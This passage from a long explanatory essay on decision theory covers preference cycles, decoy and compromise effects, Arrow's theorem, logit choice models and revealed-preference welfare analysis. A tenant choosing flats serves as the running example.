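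Their formal test is stricter, counting x as truly preferred to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y within that limit. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test. Another participant's proportions were similar, but one preference failed, so that cycle may have been noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the cycles are genuine. The most common kind resembles Tversky's, in which people accept a series of small trades and then reverse them all at once.

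The conclusion assumes that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger. The tenant with changing moods might instead check whichever attribute she is thinking of, and take the same time whether the difference is 10 euros or 300. Her two-to-one majorities would then hold for every time limit, and the test would wrongly classify her as having a real cycle. Both experiments also used gambles meant to provoke cycles, and one gave people only four seconds per choice. A tenant who takes a weekend to decide may be less prone to cycles.

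### Adding a worse option

The letting agent moved flat A ahead of flat B in the rank sum by adding flat D, which was worse than A in both respects but not worse than B in both. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people's choices can shift in the same way, which is called the attraction effect. Researchers call the added option the *decoy* and the option it is meant to help the *target*.

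In a typical experiment, reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), some people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Others could also choose a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble because it offers a lower chance of a smaller prize. Hardly anyone chose it, but the share choosing the $516 gamble rose from 14% to 28%.

Changing moods can't explain this result. If people always choose the top option in their current ranking, adding a new option can never increase the share who choose an old one. Because people were assigned to menus at random, the two groups should have had similar tastes, so at least some people must have made a choice that depended on an option they had no intention of taking. The result also violates Luce's IIA, since the safer gamble was about six times as popular as the riskier one without the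 decoy and less than three times as popular with it.

Frederick and colleagues were not trying to confirm the effect, however. They suspected that it depends on describing everything in numbers, and gave other participants the same choices with one attribute in pictures. The chance of winning appeared as part of a wheel, and the picture quality of a television as a photograph. This is what the decoy did to the target's share:

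| Target | Numbers only | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 14% to 28% | 24% to 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 21% to 37% | 34% to 35% |
| Television at $350 | 33% to 57% | 53% to 35% |

With pictures the effect disappeared, and for the television it seemed to reverse. (The reversal was not quite significant, and it did not come back when they repeated the study with about 4,000 people online.)

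They also ran 19 small experiments with more natural choices, such as drinks that people tasted. One closely resembled the tenant's problem. People chose between a flat of 530 square feet with a view of the ocean and one of 910 square feet that looked out on other apartments. The decoy was a flat of 905 square feet with the same view as the larger flat, but through a dirty window. The share choosing the larger flat went from 43% to 48%, which is well within chance. Over the 19 experiments, the target's share rose three times, stayed the same twice and fell 14 times. Some fall is normal because a few people choose the decoy, but a sizeable attraction effect should have raised the target's share more often. In one experiment, the share choosing Volvic spring water fell by 18 percentage points when the decoy was a water labelled Duck Fart Spring Water.

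Across their 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five that used only numbers, in two of five that added pictures or words to a full set of numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce some well-known demonstrations. One was Dan Ariely's report in *Predictably Irrational* that a decoy raised the target's share among his business students from 32% to 84%. Another was a 2013 finding by other researchers that the effect occurs when people judge the size of rectangles, which would have shown that it doesn't need numbers.

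The letting agent may therefore influence the tenant's choice more with a spreadsheet than with a viewing. Rents and travel times are numbers in both cases, but light, noise and the state of the kitchen are not numbers at a viewing. There was no clear effect in the ocean view experiment when even a single photograph was used.

### The option in the middle

In 1989, Itamar Simonson described a related pattern, the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes. In an experiment he later published with Tversky, people who chose between two Minolta cameras, at about $170 and $240, split evenly. When the choice included a third camera at about $470, the $240 camera's share rose to 57%, the $170 camera's share fell to 22%, and 21% chose the most expensive one.

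The rank sum does not help here. The cheapest camera ranks first on price and last on quality, the most expensive ranks last on price and first on quality, and the middle one ranks second on both, so all three get four points. Before the third camera was added, the other two had three points each, so adding it leaves them tied.

### Do people compare ranks?

Some theorists have built the rank sum into a model of how people choose. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, assume that a person pays a certain amount of attention to each attribute, between 0 and 1. An option earns the same points on each attribute as in the rank sum, but they count in proportion to the attention. If the menu has m options and there are n attributes, the probability of choosing x is

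2 × (sum over the attributes of attention × points for x) / (n × m × (m + 1)).

Whatever probability is left over is the chance of choosing nothing.

Suppose the tenant gives commute an attention of 0.9 and rent 0.6. With only A and B available, A is first on rent and second on commute, so the probability of choosing A is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9)/6, or 35%. For B it is 40%. When the agent adds D, A is still first on rent and second on commute, but these ranks now earn three points and two. B gets one point on rent and three on commute. The probabilities become 30% for A and 27.5% for B, so the decoy has put A ahead. With two attributes and this kind of decoy, the order reverses whenever rent gets less attention than commute but more than half as much.

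This is an attraction effect as Basu Mallik and colleagues define it: a change in which option is more popular. But A's probability falls, from 35% to 30%. No option can become more likely under this rule when a menu grows from two options to three, because the denominator doubles, while an option that had one or two points on an attribute can gain at most one. In the experiments with gambles, however, the target's share rose from 14% to 28% in one and from 21% to 37% in the other. The rule also makes the decoy far too popular. It gives D a probability of 17.5%, more than half of A's, whereas only two of the 127 people who saw the decoy at $507 chose it.

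Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that their rule can't produce the compromise effect, which they define strictly as the middle option being chosen most often. If the tenant compares the city-centre flat K, the suburban flat L and the flat M at the edge of the city by rent and commute alone, L is second on both. Its points on each attribute are therefore the average of K's and M's, and so is its probability of being chosen. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so L can't be the most popular flat, however the tenant divides her attention. Adding K can still make L a little more popular relative to M if rent gets more attention than commute. They suggest that a rule in which the points rise in unequal steps might do better.

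The television experiment is harder on any explanation by ranks. The three sets were:

| Television | Price | Picture quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $503 | 8.0 |
| Target | $350 | 5.5 |
| Decoy | $339 | 3.5 |

The decoy costs $11 less than the target, so it is not worse in every respect. The order by price is decoy, target, competitor, and the order by quality is the reverse, so the target is second on both. Its rank sum equals the competitor's both before and after the decoy is added. Yet when people saw these figures, the target's share rose from 33% to 57%, making it the most popular of the three. The order on each attribute can't explain this change. More likely, people noticed that the decoy costs only slightly less than the target and looks much worse.

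Simonson and Tversky explained the effect by the sizes of the differences between options. Going from the decoy to the target costs $11 for two points of quality, or $5.50 a point. Going from the target to the competitor costs $153 for 2.5 points, or about $61 a point, which looks expensive next to the first rate. Frederick and colleagues point out that nobody can work out such a rate from a photograph, which might be why pictures removed the effect. On this account, people use too much cardinal information rather than too little, and let the rate between two televisions influence what they will pay for a third.

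### When a reversal makes sense

Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that people may show the attraction effect because they are choosing as well as they can with imperfect information, not because they are making a mistake. In their model, people can only roughly calculate what each option is worth, but they can also compare options on one attribute at a time, again with some error. Someone who makes the best use of both kinds of information will show the attraction and compromise effects.

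A simplified case shows how a decoy can be informative. Suppose that, as far as the tenant can tell, each flat is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to her. A and B then each have an expected value of 50. When she sees that A is better than D on both rent and commute, A's expected value rises to about 67, the average for the better of two flats drawn at random from this range. B is not clearly better than any other flat, so its expected value stays at 50 and A is now the better choice.

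This works only if she is unsure what A is worth and D turned up by chance. If she has already decided how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter journey, she learns nothing from D. If an agent chose D because it is slightly worse than A, the fact that A is better is no evidence that A is good, since an agent can always find such a flat.

George Farmer, Howes and others tested whether the attraction effect persists when one gamble is worth more than the other. Earlier experiments had mostly used options of about equal value, so the choice made little difference to the expected payoff. Farmer and his colleagues found that the effect survived when the options differed somewhat in expected value and disappeared when they differed a lot. This is what one would expect if people make a rough calculation of value and rely on easy comparisons only when it leaves them in doubt.

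Paulo Natenzon's *Random Choice and Learning* (2019) starts instead from the fact that some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. The tenant can see at once that A is better than D, but has to think hard about A and B. While she is still unsure, the easy comparison gives her a reason to favour A, much as in the example above. Natenzon also derives the compromise effect from this model, and he applied it to data on how frogs choose their mates. Unlike a rule based on ranks, the model does not require the decoy to be worse on every attribute. The cheap television is easy to compare with the target because they cost nearly the same and the target has a far better picture.

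Neither Howes's nor Natenzon's explanation easily accounts for why the decoy swayed people who saw the chance of winning as a number but not people who saw it as a wheel. The people who saw wheels could tell that the decoy was inferior, since almost none of them chose it. They also had more trouble working out what each gamble was worth, because they did not have the exact chance of winning. A comparison they were sure of should therefore have been at least as useful to them as to the people who saw numbers.

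## What economists can and cannot assume

The decoy experiments suggest that some people's comparisons change with the menu. A more ambitious argument is that, by Arrow's theorem, such changes are unavoidable for anyone who chooses between options with several attributes. The blog post *How Individuals Can Choose, Even Though They Do Not Maximize Utility* (2012) takes up an idea that S. Abu Turab Rizvi published in 2001, which is to replace society's ranking in the theorem with one person's ranking, and each voter's ranking with an influence on that person. The post concludes that individuals "do not and need not maximize utility".

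### The argument in steps

Suppose the tenant compares flats on two or more attributes, and her lists may contain three flats or more. A careful version of the argument needs six premises:

1. On each attribute, she uses only the order of the flats.
2. One rule combines these orders on all occasions, whatever they turn out to be.
3. The rule respects dominance.
4. No attribute always decides.
5. The rule gives every menu a complete and transitive ranking.
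6. The rule ignores flats that are not on the menu.

The conclusion is that her comparison of two flats must sometimes depend on what else is on the menu.

The argument is valid. If her comparisons never depended on the menu, premise 6 would make her rule satisfy Arrow's IIA, by the earlier proof. Premises 2, 3 and 5 supply Arrow's other conditions, so one attribute would always determine her comparisons, which contradicts premise 4.

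The conclusion doesn't follow without Premise 6, which is easy to overlook. The tenant kept the order from her old rank sums after somebody else rented Z, so her comparisons didn't depend on which options were available, even though no single attribute decided them.

The blog post also claims more than the theorem supports. Arrow proved that no rule of this kind works for every profile. But a tenant who counts attributes can still rank K, L and M, the three flats at different distances from the centre, consistently, because their profile is single-peaked. Even if premise 1 is true of everyone, it doesn't follow that a given person fails to maximize utility on a given day.

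### One ranking of whole bundles

Consumer theory starts from a person's preferences over whole alternatives, not from attribute rankings. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* requires these preferences to be complete and transitive, then lists further assumptions that economists usually leave implicit. One is a version of IIA about menus. If someone prefers x when only x and y are available, she doesn't prefer y when there are other options too, and the reverse also holds. This assumption is close to menu independence and doesn't involve attributes.

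Anyone who always chooses the highest option in a fixed ranking meets this condition. Suppose each flat has a utility u, and the tenant takes the flat with the highest utility on the menu. Whether A ranks above B depends only on u(A) and u(B), and removing C changes neither number, however many attributes the flats have.

For people who always choose exactly one option, the converse also holds. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, use the name IIA for Sen's condition α and point out that choices satisfy it exactly when a single ranking explains them all. The ranking starts with the option chosen from the full set, followed by the option chosen once the first is removed, and so on. If x is the highest-ranked option on any menu, the menu's other options were all still available when x was chosen for the ranking, so by condition α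 the person also chooses x from the menu.

The theorem therefore doesn't refute consumer theory, which rejects premise 1. This is easy to miss because "ordinal" describes the ranking of whole flats in consumer theory but the information on each attribute in premise 1. Consumer theory allows the couple to drop C when its rent rises to 2,500 euros, which premise 1 rules out.

### What the theory takes for granted

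A complete ranking of all possible flats settles every trade-off between rent and commute. If the tenant can compare any two flats, she can say whether she would pay 80, 90 or 100 euros more to save ten minutes. Consumer theory assumes that she has these answers but doesn't explain how she arrived at them, and she couldn't have derived them from the orders by rent and commute.

The usual axioms even exclude the one way of ranking that Arrow's conditions allow. To represent preferences by a continuous utility function, economists assume that preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in an option cannot suddenly reverse them. The chapter gives the example of Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. Her preferences are not continuous, because she prefers the faster of two equally efficient cars but switches to the slower one if it becomes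 even slightly more efficient.

If one attribute decides the choice whenever options differ on it, and it can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, then either preferences violate continuity or the other attributes don't matter even when options tie on the deciding one. Textbook consumers therefore avoid Arrow's result by knowing how much of one thing they would give up for another.

According to the chapter, if economists took preferences as given and could say nothing about what shapes them, they would have to explain every choice by saying that the person preferred it. They couldn't predict what the tenant would think of a flat that nobody had yet built. In 1966 Kelvin Lancaster proposed a theory, mentioned by Basu Mallik and colleagues, that treats each good as a collection of attributes and assumes that consumers maximize utility over those attributes. Economists can use it to make predictions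 about new goods, but only if they know, or estimate from choices, how the consumer weighs the attributes.

Economists could also protect menu independence by describing the options more finely. If the tenant prefers A to B when D is on the list and B to A when E is, they could count "A with D on the list" and "A with E on the list" as different options. Her reversal would disappear, but no choices could then count as evidence against menu independence. The philosopher John Broome, whom the chapter cites, would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Taking the last apple differs in this way from taking one of two, but renting A is the same outcome whether or not the agent also mentioned D.

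An economist can assume that the tenant has an ordinal utility function over flats and that her comparisons are menu independent, however many attributes the flats have. But the economist can't explain this by saying that she knows only how flats rank on each attribute and combines those rankings by a rule that meets the theorem's other premises. This restricts theories of how people form preferences, and it matters whenever a researcher models consumers as counting advantages or adding up ranks.

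### Can ordinal utility exist?

Kemp and Grace claim that trade-offs between ordinal attributes leave many pairs of options unranked. For example, if Andrew's restaurant is cheaper but Brian's has better food, neither is better on both attributes. With two uncorrelated attributes, a person could rank only half of all pairs of restaurants, and fewer if good food tends to be expensive. They make an exception for rules without trade-offs, such as ranking by price and using food quality only to break ties.

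But a rank sum is also an exception, and it does allow trade-offs. A restaurant that ranks two places lower on price can make up for it by ranking three places higher on food. This gives a complete ranking from ordinal attributes, so Kemp and Grace are wrong that none is possible. However, the comparison of Andrew's with Brian's then depends on which other restaurants are in town, and Kemp and Grace's argument works only if they add an assumption that rules this out.

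Kemp and Grace treat utility inferred from observed preferences separately. They accept that a confirmed ranking of all the options would justify calling it ordinal and nothing more, but they doubt whether people can produce one. Comparing every pair of 20 photographs takes 190 comparisons. An efficient sorting method needs at most 69, but it assumes that preferences are transitive, so it can't also test whether they are. When Kemp and Grace asked 40 people to assess 20 photographs in any way they liked, 30 gave marks out of 10 or 20 and only two produced a ranking.

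This is good evidence that people find marking easier than ranking, but it doesn't show that the marks measure differences in utility, because nobody checked whether the step from 5 to 6 meant as much as the step from 8 to 9. A list of marks is also a complete ranking, with ties, so people may simply be using numbers to keep track of an order. Kemp and Grace warn against assuming that utility has an interval scale, since preferences can shift with the task a researcher sets.

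### Red buses and blue buses

When economists estimate demand from data, they often make a different assumption, Luce's IIA, which concerns choice probabilities. To see its best-known problem, suppose that half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable, and nobody cares about the colour.

Before the change, the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers was 1 to 1, and Luce's IIA requires it to stay the same. The two buses are equally attractive, so their ratio is also 1 to 1. Each option must therefore get a third of the commuters, and the share who drive must fall from 50% to 33%. In reality, we would expect half to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus, which makes the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers 2 to 1.

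The *logit model*, which Daniel McFadden developed for studying choices like these, implies Luce's IIA. It gives each option j a utility Vⱼ + εⱼ. The first part depends on things the researcher can observe, such as cost and travel time, and the second covers everything else. The model assumes that the second parts are independent of one another and follow the same bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. The probability of choosing j from m options is then

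exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + … + exp(Vₘ)).

If we divide the probability of one option by that of another, the denominators cancel and leave exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which doesn't depend on any third option.

The problem arises because the model treats a commuter's unrecorded reasons for liking each bus as independent. In the model, someone who likes the red bus because they can read on the way is no more likely than anyone else to like the blue one, so the second bus gives every driver another chance of finding a bus they like. With this distribution, having two equally good buses has the same effect as raising the V of a single bus by ln 2, or about 0.69, which increases the buses' share from a half to two thirds.

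A *nested logit* model puts similar options into groups and lets their unobserved parts be correlated. For a group of buses, it replaces V with λ × ln(sum of exp(Vⱼ/λ)), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the buses are closer substitutes. If V is zero for the car and for both buses, the results are:

| λ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
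| 0.1 | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |

Luce's IIA still holds within the group of buses, since the ratio of red-bus to blue-bus passengers doesn't depend on the car. But the researcher has to choose the groups, and flats are harder to group than buses.

*Mixed logit* instead lets tastes vary between people. Suppose that, when there is one bus, half the commuters choose the car nine times in ten and the other half choose the bus nine times in ten. Luce's IIA holds within each half, so after the blue bus is added, the first half drive 9 times in 11 and the second half 1 time in 19. Overall, 43.5% of journeys are by car and 28.2% on each bus, so the ratio of car journeys to red bus journeys has risen from 1 to about 1.5. In practice, researchers usually let the weight on cost or travel time vary continuously from person to person.

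Pooling different people's choices can even reverse which of two options is more popular. Suppose 44 of 100 commuters always drive and 56 always take a bus. When the only bus is red, it beats the car by 56 to 44. If a blue bus is added and the bus riders split evenly, the red bus loses to the car by 28 to 44, although nobody has changed their mind about driving. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that treating a varied group as one representative person can produce such reversals even when each member satisfies simple scalability. Under this condition, which is weaker than Luce's, each option affects choices only through a single value.

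An obvious remedy is to count the two buses as one option. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) proves that researchers can treat a group of goods as a single good if the mix of goods within it doesn't depend on what else is available. The buses may meet this condition, but the "outside option", the category for people who buy none of the goods the researcher studies, is less likely to, because its contents vary with incomes and nearby shops.

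Arrow's theorem implies none of these failures. A logit model of the housing market might set V = −(rent + 10 × minutes of travel)/100, with rent in euros. The model uses measurements and a rate of trade-off, so premise 1 is false, and V ranks the flats the same way on every menu. Luce's IIA then holds even though the flats have several attributes. Each of the 100 commuters also has a ranking that doesn't depend on the menu, but Luce's IIA fails for the group. Whether Luce's IIA holds depends on how similar the options are in ways the model leaves out.

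The mistake can be expensive. In a logit model, the average utility of a person's best option is the logarithm of the denominator in the choice probabilities, plus a constant. Adding the blue bus raises it from ln 2 to ln 3, a gain of 0.41. If a unit of utility is worth 10 euros a month, the model implies that a second bus color is worth about 4 euros a month to each commuter. Nested logit with λ at 0.1 reduces this to 35 cents.

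### Choosing by several rankings

If someone's choices really depend on the menu, no single ranking explains them, but several together might. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler look for the smallest set of rankings such that every choice is the best available option on at least one of the rankings. Suppose the tenant counts attributes when she compares two of her first three flats, so that she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and she picks A when all three are available. The order by rent (A, B, C) explains every choice except C over A, and the order by size (C, A, B) explains that choice.

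This method can explain any choices, so by itself it predicts nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Their proof takes an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full set and, for each other option, makes a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b, that option is first in its own ranking. If the person chooses b from a menu, at least one option must be missing from that menu, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first. They also show that as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need all N − 1 rankings. An explanation is therefore informative only when it needs far fewer rankings than that.

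Even when a few rankings can explain a person's choices, those rankings may not reflect the person's reasons. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine on the list. With eight wines, three rankings can explain their choices, but none resembles the likely reason, which is that they think the cheapest wine will be bad.

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, get firmer predictions by fixing the order in which a person uses two criteria. The first criterion removes some options and the second picks from those that remain. Suppose the tenant drops any flat that is more than ten minutes further away than another on the list, then takes the cheapest one left. When she compares the flats in pairs, this rule produces the same cycle among U, V and W as before. When all three are available, she drops U because W is 20 minutes closer, then takes V because it is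 cheaper than W.

Choices provably fit this method exactly when they meet two conditions. One, called expansion, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen when the menus are combined. The other limits how choices can reverse. If a diner chooses steak over fish when they are the only options, and still chooses steak when many pizzas are added, she can't switch to fish when only a few are added.

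Expansion rules out some attraction effects. If the tenant takes B over A and B over D, she must also take B from A, B and D, so the agent can't use D to move her to A. A decoy could work only if she would choose it over B in a direct comparison. Using more than two criteria doesn't remove this restriction, so the theory is much easier to refute than that of Kalai and colleagues. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which 64% of people produced at least one cycle among three options, but many cycles don't recur, as Rose found with his list of crimes.

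The attraction effect is central to de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*. They imagine two selves, one for each attribute, who bargain over the choice. Each self gives an option one point for every option on the menu that it beats on that self's attribute. The person then chooses the option whose lower score is highest. Here are the scores for A and B, first alone and then with D:

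| Menu | A: rent, commute | B: rent, commute | D: rent, commute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | – | A or B |
| A, B, D | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | A |

Unlike the rank sum, this rule also produces the compromise effect. If K, L and M differ only in rent and commute, L scores one point on each attribute, while K and M each score zero on one, so the rule picks L. It also picks the $350 television, which was second on both price and picture quality. So ranks can explain that result after all, if people look at an option's worse score instead of adding the two. They still can't explain why pictures removed the effect, since the order of the televisions was the same with or without them.

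The bargaining rule meets all six premises of the argument about economists. It uses only the orders on the menu, respects dominance, gives every menu a complete and transitive ranking, and lets neither attribute always decide. Its comparisons depend on the menu, as the argument requires. But it treats the two attributes so equally that two flats on their own tie whenever each is better on one attribute. Few tenants would be indifferent between two flats if one were a euro cheaper and an hour further away, yet the rule ranks them equally until a third flat is added to the menu.

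Adding selves to a theory lets it fit more choices, but with enough selves it may fit any pattern of choices. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even when a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences are combined, the theory typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. An economist who can add another attribute after every surprising choice has the same problem. Testing the theory requires independent evidence of which attributes the person considers.

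### What choices reveal about welfare

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose. If the tenant takes A when she could have had B, they infer that she is better off with A. This inference fails if she takes A when D is on the list and B when E is, because it then implies that each flat is better for her than the other.

The problem extends to policy. Choosing A over B implies that she values saving a minute of commuting at less than 3.33 euros a month, and choosing B implies that she values it at more. If a city used her choice to decide whether a faster bus was worth paying for, its conclusion about whether saving her ten minutes was worth more or less than 33 euros a month would depend on which flats the letting agent had shown her.

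*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) compares several proposals for judging welfare when choices don't fit the standard model. Most of them equate welfare with well-being. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) looks instead for a foundation in choice. Using choices alone, we could cautiously call x better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The tenant never takes D when she could have A, so A is better than D. But she has chosen each of A and B when the other was available, so this test leaves them unranked. If her choices between flats often depend on the menu, we may learn little from the test beyond which flats dominate which.

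One could instead try to find out which of her rankings reflects her real interests. For the tenant who shortlists by commute and then chooses by rent, choices alone don't even settle what the second ranking is. When W is available, she always eliminates U on commute before comparing rents, so nobody can tell from her choices whether she would otherwise prefer U or W. An observer who knows the rents can work out that preference, but still has to decide whether eliminating U was a mistake or a sign of how much she hates commuting.

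Treating the rankings as separate selves leads back to Arrow's problem, because the observer has to combine them. Peitler and Schlag discuss this for people whose preferences change over time. If an option counts as better only when every self agrees, many options are left unranked. Going by the person's long-run utility instead can override a preference that all the selves share. Their own method adds up scaled utilities, which requires cardinal information about each self. De Clippel and Eliaz mention another proposal, by Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman, that models a person's choices as a weighted combination of all possible rankings and uses that model to judge welfare.

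The reason for a reversal often matters more than its pattern. The diner who changed his order on hearing about the lobster may have been right both times, given what he knew. The tenant who switches to A because of D can't be defended in this way. An observer who sees only the two sets of choices can't tell these cases apart. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that a model that omits someone's motives or values needs correcting, whether or not her choices violate IIA.
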